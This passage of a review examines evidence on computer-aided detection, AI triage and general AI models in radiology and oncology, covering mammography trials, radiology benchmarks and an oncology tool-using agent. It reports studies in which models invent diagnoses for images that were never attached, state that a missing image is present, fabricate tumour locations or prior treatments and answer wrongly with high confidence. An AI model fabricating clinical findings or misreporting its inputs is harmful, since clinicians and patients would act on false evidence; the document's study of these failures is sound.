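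A large randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), enrolled 31,057 women and compared one reader using CAD with two readers, the standard arrangement in British screening. It therefore could not isolate the effect of CAD marks on a single reader.

Differences in prevalence explain some of the disagreement. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reviewed 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screen. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of cancer-free cases they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. That looks like a reasonable tradeoff in a test set where a quarter of the women have cancer. If the same changes held in a population where five women in 1,000 have it, CAD would find about one extra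 cancer for every 140 extra false recalls. This estimate is rough because the cancers in the test set were unusually hard to see, but it is close to the 157 recalls that Fenton's team estimated.

Together, the studies are good evidence that CAD of this generation increased recalls in at least some clinics and found few, if any, additional cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies that reached much the same result. The clinic data are weaker evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers, and experiments provide better evidence on that question.

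### Why the marks did not help more

Most CAD marks were false. Alberdi and colleagues report that earlier evaluations of ImageChecker found a sensitivity of around 90% and an average of 2.06 marks per case. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, the software would mark four or five of the cancers and make about 2,060 marks, or roughly 460 for each cancer marked. The radiologist would have found most of those cancers anyway. Even on the optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal only one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and Lehman and colleagues calculate that the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to benefit from it.

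A radiologist in this position soon learns that a mark is weak evidence of cancer. The absence of a mark can seem more informative, because the software marks most cancers. Alberdi and colleagues tested how readers are affected when the absence of a mark is misleading. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately included many that the software had got wrong. It had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on eleven and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers saw the cases with CAD, and 19 others saw them without it.

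Readers with CAD recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 46%. For the wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 53% and 66%. These are omission errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without CAD also did better on the correctly marked cancers, recalling 90% to the other group's 81%. This difference was not significant, but it could mean that they were better readers or more willing to recall. Subtracting those nine points from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers leaves 16 points.

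The researchers tried to hide from the readers how much less reliable the software was on this set. The readers had all used it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five rated the marks as more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

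Strict second-reader use should have prevented these errors, because a missing mark gives a reader no reason to reverse a decision to recall a woman. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks could still do harm. Readers might end their search early, or they might see an abnormality and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless, which would be using a detection tool to make a diagnosis.

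A Dutch group hid the CAD marks until the reader asked about a particular spot, to encourage better use of the tool. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately this way than with marks displayed from the start. The reader had to notice something before consulting the tool, so the marks had less opportunity to influence where the reader looked. General AI models call tools in a similar way.

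### Who gained and who lost

Averages can hide effects of this kind. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers each read 180 mammograms, including 60 that showed cancer, both with and without CAD. The original analysis found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data, scoring each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who cannot tell cancers from normal cases scores 0, and one who makes no errors scores 1. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided.

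For the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, a gain of about 32 correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points, a loss of about 13 correct decisions out of about 90.

The loss among the best readers is less certain than it sounds, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the pattern in the data, and they call the analysis exploratory. Readers selected for high unaided scores will also tend to score a little lower on any second reading, although the researchers doubt that this had much influence.

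The finding about the tool itself is easier to trust. The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. It tended to fail on the same patients as the readers did, so it gave them the least help with the cancers they found difficult.

### Wrong advice from newer systems

Later systems can give the radiologist a judgement about a finding as well as its location. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. The experimenters chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

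RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, though the very experienced group had only five radiologists.

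These drops are too large to dismiss, but they are not override rates, because they compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions rather than aided and unaided readings. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion, and correct suggestions may have raised the 80% figures.

A more recent pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues does include unaided readings, and it uses a commercial AI tool's real mistakes. Ten readers assessed the same 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the tool had missed fell from 71% to 39%, but their specificity on the 14 normal cases that it had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. The tool attached a score to each mark, and low scores may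 have helped readers dismiss spots that had worried them before.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with the tool. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Overall averages could hide a larger change at the site of the cancer, but the results are consistent with readers often looking at the abnormality and then being reassured because the tool had not flagged it.

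### Using AI to sort cases

The best evidence for newer, deep-learning systems comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

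This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. A stronger test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered almost 106,000 women. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and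 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse, but the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Jeff Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers with AI.

Sensitivity rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Epocrates reports specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000, and much less from the 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging, but the trial has not yet shown that finding them saves lives.

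A false mark gives the radiologist one more spot to dismiss and sometimes leads to an unnecessary recall. When the tool sorts mammograms instead, a falsely high score only leads to a second reading. A falsely low score is more serious, but one radiologist still examines the mammogram. In the same comparison of Transpara versions on Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version gave it to 93.5%.

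*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software in MASAI also gave radiologists decision support while they read, so the trial did not test sorting alone. Sorting alone reduces the number of readers for most examinations, which should not reveal more cancers than two readers would find. The extra cancers probably came from the decision support, or from radiologists searching harder when they knew a case was high-risk. The trial is therefore some evidence that a sufficiently accurate tool can help human readers directly, as the CAD specialists had hoped.

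Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists and used the AI as an independent third reader. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could still add a false alarm, but the lack of an AI flag could not reassure the radiologists during their first readings.

It is unclear how far these gains will transfer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but estimated that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly range from 0.73 to 0.96. It also notes that the increase in cancers found has support from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country.

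### What carries over to a general model

Testing the tool alone is inadequate when it will be paired with a general model, as it was when CAD was paired with radiologists. The evidence behind the 1998 approval showed that CAD could mark cancers, but not how readers would respond when it was wrong. Developers of a paired system need to measure directly how the general model responds to the tool's errors. They should report those cases separately, because an overall average could hide the problem, as it did in the British trial. They should also check whether the tool and the general model fail on the same patients.

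A general model can also misinterpret a tool's negative result. "No nodule detected" may mean that the lung is clear or that the tool missed the nodule, and its value as evidence depends on the tool's miss rate among similar patients. Some readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study seemed unaware that this rate had changed, even after reading all 60 cases. A general model that handles each patient in a fresh session has no series of cases to learn from, so it needs the miss rate included in the tool's description or in the result itself.

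Other problems depend more on human attention. Readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more, a serious delay in a busy clinic. Software does not get tired after dismissing 2,000 false marks, and it can process every region of an image whether or not a tool has marked it. Dratsch has suggested making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions, which has no obvious equivalent for a general model. His suggestion of showing the tool's confidence does apply to a general model. The risk of taking the absence of a mark as reassurance also applies, because that error of judgement can occur without any lapse of attention.

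Second-reader use may be easier to enforce with a general model than in a clinic, where it depends on radiologists following the procedure under time pressure. Ordinary software could withhold the tool's output until the general model had recorded its own reading of the image, then log any change. Reviewers could use the log to count how often the tool's output corrected the model's reading and how often it introduced an error. This works only if the general model can read the image reasonably well by itself. It would not work in a design like CXReasonAgent, where the general model never receives the X-ray and the tool is the only reader.

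## General models reading scans alone, and with specialist help

A general model can check a narrow tool only if it reads scans well itself, and in September 2025 even the best ones did not. That month the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of 50 cases chosen to be hard. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%. The best general model, GPT-5, got 30%.

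Those figures were soon out of date. In November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The model correctly diagnosed acute appendicitis in a case where GPT-5 had not reliably found the appendix and had diagnosed a different bowel disorder.

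### RadLE 2.0

The second version has 200 cases and also tests whether models are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab ran 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. Models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with the same confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

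Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, which ignores confidence, and was nearly level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. The lab plans to keep adding new models, so the top model score may soon rise.

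A model's score depends heavily on whether it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The maximum works out to 10 points per case. Suppose a model gets 120 of the 200 cases right and gives every answer with full confidence. It earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on half of its 80 errors without giving up any correct answers, it would have scored 800 and beaten every model in the test. The CRASH Lab found that several models would have done much better by guessing less. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine did worst in this respect, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers with high confidence.

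Near-human accuracy on RadLE also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other tests. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven current systems 32 difficult cases from real patients, and experts graded the free-text answers. Each system passed between 5 and 8 cases, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was among those that passed 5. The low scores partly reflect how the cases were selected, since the paper's subtitle describes them as edge cases where frontier models fail, but a surgical trainee is expected to handle this material.

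### Why the gap in confidence matters more

Two models with the same accuracy can pose very different risks, depending on how they express uncertainty when they are wrong. If a model misreads a scan but flags its reading as uncertain, a doctor can look again, but the doctor gets no such warning when a model confidently describes a fracture that isn't there.

Confidence also affects how much a paired system gains from its tools, because the general model often decides when to call them. Suppose a model misreads 250 of 1,000 scans. If it has low confidence on 200 of those and calls a tool that is right 90% of the time, the tool can correct about 180 errors. If it has low confidence on only 50, that falls to about 45. The formula given earlier misses this effect because it treats cases with and without a tool call as equally hard. Software could force a call on every case, but an overconfident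 model could still reject a correct result.

Human readers respond to how a model presents its suggestions as well as to their accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were better at rejecting the wrong ones.

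Radiologists are not perfectly calibrated either. MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* (2025) found that they tend to be overconfident when they write "very likely" and underconfident when they write "possibly". Radiologists outscored the models on RadLE 2.0, but their 988.7 out of 2,000 was still far below the maximum.

### Diagnoses without a scan

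The clearest cases of fabrication come from experiments that leave out the image. In the test by Asadi and colleagues mentioned earlier, the 200 questions covered 20 categories and gave no hint that the image was missing. One asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models invented descriptions more than 60% of the time. For most models, this rose to 90–100% when the researchers added the kind of instructions that benchmark testers commonly use.

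This also casts doubt on the benchmarks. Across six widely used tests, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions and answer options, so a hospital can't rely on a high ReXVQA score alone as evidence that a model can read X-rays.

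To isolate the models' visual ability, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models could answer without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge with images, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.8% to 52.3% and GPT-5.1 from 65.5% to 41.1%. These drops exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the deleted questions include easy ones and lucky guesses, and the remaining ones are those where a guess from the text leads to the wrong answer. On the microscopy test, GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4%, below the 20% that random guessing would get on five options. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

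A model can appear to diagnose from an image when it is only guessing from the text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 200 yes-or-no questions, half about findings that were present and half about findings that were not. LLaVA-Med-7B, a small medical model, answered 197 of them, always with yes. Those answers would have looked like good performance on a set of mostly diseased patients. Radiologists were more accurate than every system tested, though two of them agreed on only 81% of cases.

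In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models to find out what determines the invented diagnosis. Vohra sent 11,700 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each requesting a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole. Each prompt said that one image was attached, although none was, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of responses and declined in the rest, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

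GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 combinations of scan and patient description, and Claude did so in six. Gemini did so at most three times in 100 for any described patient. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 chest X-ray requests from young Black men and 77 of 100 from young Black women. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 requests from a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined all 100 requests.

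Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so Vohra can't tell whether the models had learned a bias or a real difference in prevalence. Even a real difference would not justify these answers, because fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, according to a cancer centre that Sapio cites.

The 18% can't be read as an improvement on the earlier 60%. The models Vohra tested had to fill in a form that included a field for whether an image was present, and they could leave the diagnosis blank, which may have made it easier to decline. The form also disabled Claude's extended reasoning.

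The form exposed a problem with passing the general model's output to other software. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A reviewer who read the explanations would have counted these as refusals, while a program that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded melanoma. The program could not have used the image-presence field to detect the missing images, because Claude marked the image as present in all 100 responses.

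A paired system has some built-in protection against describing a missing image. A segmentation network cannot outline a heart without an image, so it will normally return an error, and ordinary software can check that a file is attached before any model runs. Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study on heart imaging in which a coordinating program compared each model's answers with and without the image and with the question reworded. The individual models still described absent images, but the combined system's rate of doing so fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

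A model that has the image but invents findings is harder to guard against. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) gave three leading models synthetic clinical photographs, some paired with mismatched X-rays. The models sometimes invented findings in the photograph that supported the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray. A file check would not catch this. A general model might likewise invent findings that support a tool's result, and the trace would then appear to contain two pieces of evidence when there was only one.

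### Where the general models fail

Several recent studies suggest that the main weakness of general models is visual perception, rather than reasoning or operating software. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) connected ten current models to a working radiology viewer. In one task, the model had to find an abnormality on a chest CT and outline it. The models operated the viewer competently, scoring at least 89% for carrying out their tool calls, but they scored only 0–25% for the outlines. When the researchers removed access to the image and supplied the finding through a simulated detector, scores on the same task rose to 69–100%.

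This strongly supports the paired design, but the result is an upper bound because the simulated detector supplied the right answer. A real one would miss some nodules and mark some blood vessels as nodules. The weakest model lost 31% of the marks even though it only had to use a correct finding, which is another sign that the accuracy of the final answer when the tool is right (k in the earlier formula) can be well below 1.

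*RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used simpler tasks to investigate why medical models overlooked abnormalities when writing CT reports. The models still made errors when asked directly whether a given disease was present, and when asked only about a lesion's location, size and shape. Poor report writing therefore can't be the whole explanation.

More reasoning time may not fix general models' mistakes in reading scans. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with errors on text and symbols. The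 study dates from November 2026, so the models were not obsolete, but it used everyday pictures rather than scans.

### Two ways of combining generalists and specialists

Researchers have tried adding specialist perception without tool calls. GSCo, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, pairs small specialist models with a general medical model called MedDr, which makes the final decision. *GSCo* (2024), the original preprint, describes two routes. MedDr receives the specialist's prediction as a reference, and it also receives similar cases that the specialist finds in its training data. The specialists run before MedDr decides, so MedDr can't choose the wrong tool or fail to call one.

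HospiMedica's *Collaborative AI System Improves Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) gives results for skin lesions. The team trained the specialist on one public image collection and tested it on another. MedDr alone scored 0.7545, the specialist alone 0.8292 and the combination 0.8420. The combination therefore scored almost nine points higher than MedDr but just over one point higher than the specialist. A hospital that only wanted skin lesions classified might reasonably use the specialist alone. The combination makes more sense if the hospital also wants a written report or answers to follow-up questions. Six of seven radiologists preferred GSCo's chest X-ray reports to those of a specialist report-writing model.

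The team also gave MedDr misleading inputs suggesting that tumour images were normal. It still identified 67.6% of the tumours but missed roughly a third. MedDr might have missed some of those anyway, so 67.6% is not the rate at which it overrides wrong inputs, but the result shows that putting a general model in charge gives only partial protection against a specialist model's errors.

*Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SuG, that merges the specialist's knowledge into a single model during training, so there is no separate tool output to misread or discard. SuG first learns to outline organs and tumours from CT scans that people have labelled voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). It then uses its own organ outlines to match each part of the scan with the sentences about that organ in the radiologist's report. In the last stage, the tumour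 outlines train it to attend to the right place when looking for a disease. To diagnose, it compares the scan with two written descriptions, one with the disease and one without, and scores which matches more closely.

On abdominal CT, the best generalist had an average AUC of 84.9% across 54 diseases. Three earlier methods, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to use both kinds of training, reached 85.8–86.7%, and SuG reached 90.1%. The adapted methods are imperfect comparisons because their designers built them for specialist tasks and a rival team adapted them.

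The averages also hide large differences between organs. One of the adapted methods, OpenVocabCT, beat the best generalist by 85.0% to 72.6% on the gallbladder and by 94.2% to 82.9% on the spleen, but it lost by 68.1% to 92.7% on the parts of the lungs visible in an abdominal scan. A plausible reason is that the specialist training data came from abdominal tumours. A buyer who saw only the average would expect a small improvement on every organ.

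Specialist tools don't always prevent fabrication, either. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) cites a reader study by Hong in which radiologists compared several systems. The hallucination rate was 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, a single model trained for radiology, 10.8% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5, and 53.8% for MedRAX, the tool-using chest X-ray agent mentioned earlier. Mall and colleagues work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad, but Hong's study was peer-reviewed and used readers from three large hospital groups. It compared whole systems built on different models, so it can't show that the tools caused MedRAX's errors.

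### Will better general models make narrow tools unnecessary?

The case that general models could read scans alone rests mostly on how fast they are improving. On the same 50 RadLE cases, the best score rose from 30% to 57% in about two months. SuG and RadSight, which Liu and colleagues trained on 8.37 million examples focused on perception, suggest that general models see poorly at least partly because of how they are trained. Mall and colleagues, whose company makes narrow finding detectors and considers them very accurate, agree with supporters of general models that such tools cover only one part of a radiologist's work.

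If the trend continues, the accuracy advantage of many narrow tools will probably disappear. It may already have disappeared for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that SuG beats specialist models on several important tumour benchmarks.

A hospital can measure a narrow tool's error rate on a stated task before using it and monitor it afterwards, which defenders of these tools can cite in their favour. The hospital can measure a general model's error rate too, by fixing the model version, the wording of the question and the format of the answer, then testing it on scans with known diagnoses. The measurement would be as reliable as any tool's for that one task, because the hospital would in effect have turned the general model into a narrow tool.

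General models appeal to doctors because they can be asked open-ended questions, but an error rate measured with one wording may not hold for another. Segmentation tools don't have this problem because they aren't asked questions. When Vohra changed one word in a prompt, Claude went from 94 melanoma diagnoses to none. The prompts included no image, and a real scan should make the answers more consistent.

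A single model that covers many diseases also takes more retesting after an update than a set of separate tools. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs around 380 patients who have the disease. The first round of testing for all 54 diseases in SuG's abdominal test would therefore take more than 20,000 positive examples, whether the hospital used one model or 54 separate tools. After updating one tool, the hospital would repeat only that tool's test, but an update to the single model could change its performance on any of the 54 diseases.

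Narrow tools also help build their possible replacements. Liu and colleagues took the organ outlines for RadSight's CT training from TotalSegmentator, a segmentation network. A model trained this way could learn TotalSegmentator's mistakes, which would make TotalSegmentator a poor independent check on it.

Harrison.ai allows for both designs. Its new general radiology model takes part in every task, and the company's other models can contribute where they are useful. This arrangement seems likely to outlast the accuracy gap, at least for measurements and for findings that are dangerous to miss, because a hospital can keep testing the specialist tool on its own patients as the general model changes. But the tool would be hard to justify if it were no more accurate than the general model and failed on the same patients.

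## An oncology agent that calls image classifiers

A May 2026 review, *Precision oncology*, found only one study with direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in cancer care. In that study, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to a set of medical tools and tested it on 20 fictional patients, most with cancers of the digestive system.

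Three of the tools were neural networks (vision transformers) that classified microscope slides of tumour tissue. One checked for microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA that makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy. The other two predicted mutations in KRAS and BRAF, genes that affect which drugs will work. MedSAM, a segmentation network, outlined a tumour inside a given box on a scan so the system could calculate the tumour's area. GPT-4 could also use a calculator, Google, the research database PubMed, and OncoKB, which matches mutations to drugs. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, wrote radiology reports. After the tool calls, the system always searched a library of about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents, and GPT-4 wrote an answer with citations.

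### One patient, from scans to drugs

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, includes full transcripts for 11 patients. One is Ms. Xing, a 33-year-old whose bile duct cancer had come back as a single tumour in the liver. Her doctor asked whether the tumour had grown since September and which treatments were left.

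The case description gave the pixel coordinates of a box around the tumour on each of two MRI slices. GPT-4 copied them into two MedSAM calls, which produced areas of 133 and 518, and used the calculator to find that the tumour was 3.89 times as large in the second. It then searched OncoKB for the two genetic changes in the patient's laboratory report. It suggested dabrafenib with trametinib for the BRAF mutation and crizotinib or entrectinib for the ROS1 fusion. It also proposed a chemotherapy regimen and clinical trials. The slide classifier had found no microsatellite instability, but the laboratory report listed it. GPT-4 pointed out the conflict and suggested immunotherapy only if the instability was confirmed.

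This is a sensible answer, but the image tools contributed less to it than it appears from the transcript. The first box measured 15 by 25 pixels and the second 50 by 50, so the coordinates alone suggested that the tumour had grown. The case description also mentioned signs that the cancer had spread to the lining of the abdomen. The mutations came from the laboratory report, and the drugs came from OncoKB and the searches. Ferber and colleagues had trained the KRAS and BRAF classifiers on colorectal cancer, so a real patient like Ms. Xing would be outside the population they were built for.

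MedSAM mattered more for Mrs. Williams, because her case description gave the same box for both dates. MedSAM measured areas of 204 and 367, the calculator correctly gave a 1.8-fold increase, and GPT-4 wrote that this "clearly indicates progressive disease". All four raters marked this correct. According to the published paper, the agent was expected to follow RECIST, the standard criteria for judging a tumour's response to treatment. RECIST uses diameters, and a 1.8-fold increase in area is only about a 34% increase in diameter. That passes the 20% threshold for progression, but RECIST also requires at least 5 mm of growth. Mrs. Williams's tumour was described as 5 mm across, so it would have grown by less than 2 mm, too little to meet that requirement.

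Mr. Garcia's case has a similar problem. GPT-4 added up the areas of three liver tumours on the first scan and four on the second, and reported growth "by a factor of 2.14". A new tumour would count as progression, but the fourth may not have been new, because the first radiology report mentioned multiple tumours and gave positions for only three. The ratio therefore mixes growth with a change in what was measured. Ferber and colleagues present this calculation as a successful example of chaining tools.

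### How the agent scored

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls made | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Expected statements covered | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Statements rated correct | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Statements rated wrong but not harmful | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Statements rated harmful | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that fitted the claim | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

Of the other citations, 59 were irrelevant to the claims they accompanied and four contradicted them. GPT-4 missed eight required tool calls and made two unnecessary ones, which failed because the data were missing.

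The 91% is a share of statements, of which each patient's answer contained about 12, although the paper's abstract and TU Dresden's press release *AI agents for oncology* (2025) both describe it as a share of cases. The six harmful statements could have affected one to six of the 20 patients. In the 2024 transcripts, for example, Mrs. Adams had developed high blood pressure on bevacizumab, and GPT-4 suggested that she might switch to aflibercept or ramucirumab. Both drugs act on the same pathway and can also raise blood pressure.

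The raters missed at least one fabrication. GPT-4 called Mrs. Adams a candidate for "continued anti-EGFR therapy", and all four raters marked the statement correct, although nothing in her case description or the tool returns suggested that she had ever received such therapy. The paper credits the evaluation to four of its own authors, including Dyke Ferber, who designed the experiments. They did write the list of expected statements before seeing the answers, which is a useful safeguard.

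The team ran each case only once. When GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, they started again until it answered, so the results don't show how often a doctor would get no answer.

### The same tools with other models

Ferber and colleagues also gave the tools to two open-weight models, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with a slightly shortened prompt.

| Model | Required calls that succeeded | Required calls that failed | Required calls never made |
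|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 39.1% | 42.2% | 18.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8% | 50.0% | 42.2% |

Mixtral often ignored the tools, and both Mixtral and Llama often left out arguments or supplied invalid ones. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed. It invented tumour locations to pass to the imaging tool and did calculations on meaningless numbers.

When the agent invents a location, it does so before the tool runs, so checking that the answer matches the tool's output would not catch the error. The same was true of the misplaced point in the lung case described earlier. Software could instead check that the coordinates came from the radiology report or a detection tool.

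All three models are long out of date, and current ones would probably make far fewer invalid calls. GPT-4's mistakes with Mrs. Williams and Mr. Garcia may be more likely to persist in newer models, since every call in those cases was valid.

### What the jump from 30% to 87% measures

GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of the expected statements, while the full agent covered 87.2%. The abstract calls this an improvement in "decision-making accuracy", and Fan and colleagues describe it the same way in their review. But the score measures completeness, the share of checklist items that appeared in the answer, so an answer could include every item and still contain fabricated findings.

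When the team tested GPT-4 alone, they scored only completeness, so there is no baseline for wrong statements, harmful statements or bad citations. The study therefore can't show whether the tools reduced fabrication. TU Dresden nonetheless announced that hallucinations were "significantly reduced".

The baseline, GPT-4 alone, also lacked the information it needed, because it had no tools, no guideline library and none of the tools' results. Of the 67 expected statements in the 2024 version, 18 report what a scan or slide showed, such as a KRAS mutation. Many others, such as stopping a drug that doesn't work on tumours with that mutation, follow from those findings. According to Ferber and colleagues, GPT-4 alone sometimes replied that it could not solve the case and gave hypothetical answers. Such replies are the right response to missing data, but they score badly on completeness.

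To separate the effects of the tools and the library, researchers could test GPT-4 with each alone, with both and with neither, and count unsupported statements each time. They could also supply the tool results as text in the prompt to see whether letting the model call the tools adds anything. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that few studies compare systems with matched components.

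*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a study by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built medical calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. The calculators worked better than document retrieval or letting the model write code. This is good evidence that the tools themselves helped, but the study tested calculation, not image reading.

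### How much was settled in advance

The agent had less to do than a doctor reading a full scan. It saw only one slice per scan, usually chosen by a radiologist on the team. When it used MedSAM, the case description gave the tumour's position. The team also ran the slow first stage of slide analysis beforehand. The study therefore did not test whether the system could find a tumour on a complete scan, the step where many of the errors described earlier began.

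The perception tools got little independent testing. The team had no correct outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they judged MedSAM by whether the agent reached the right conclusion about the disease. That is a weak test when the boxes or the case description already point to the answer. The slide classifiers were right in all seven of the 2024 cases that used them, but their training data and the test slides both came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, so results on another hospital's slides could be worse.

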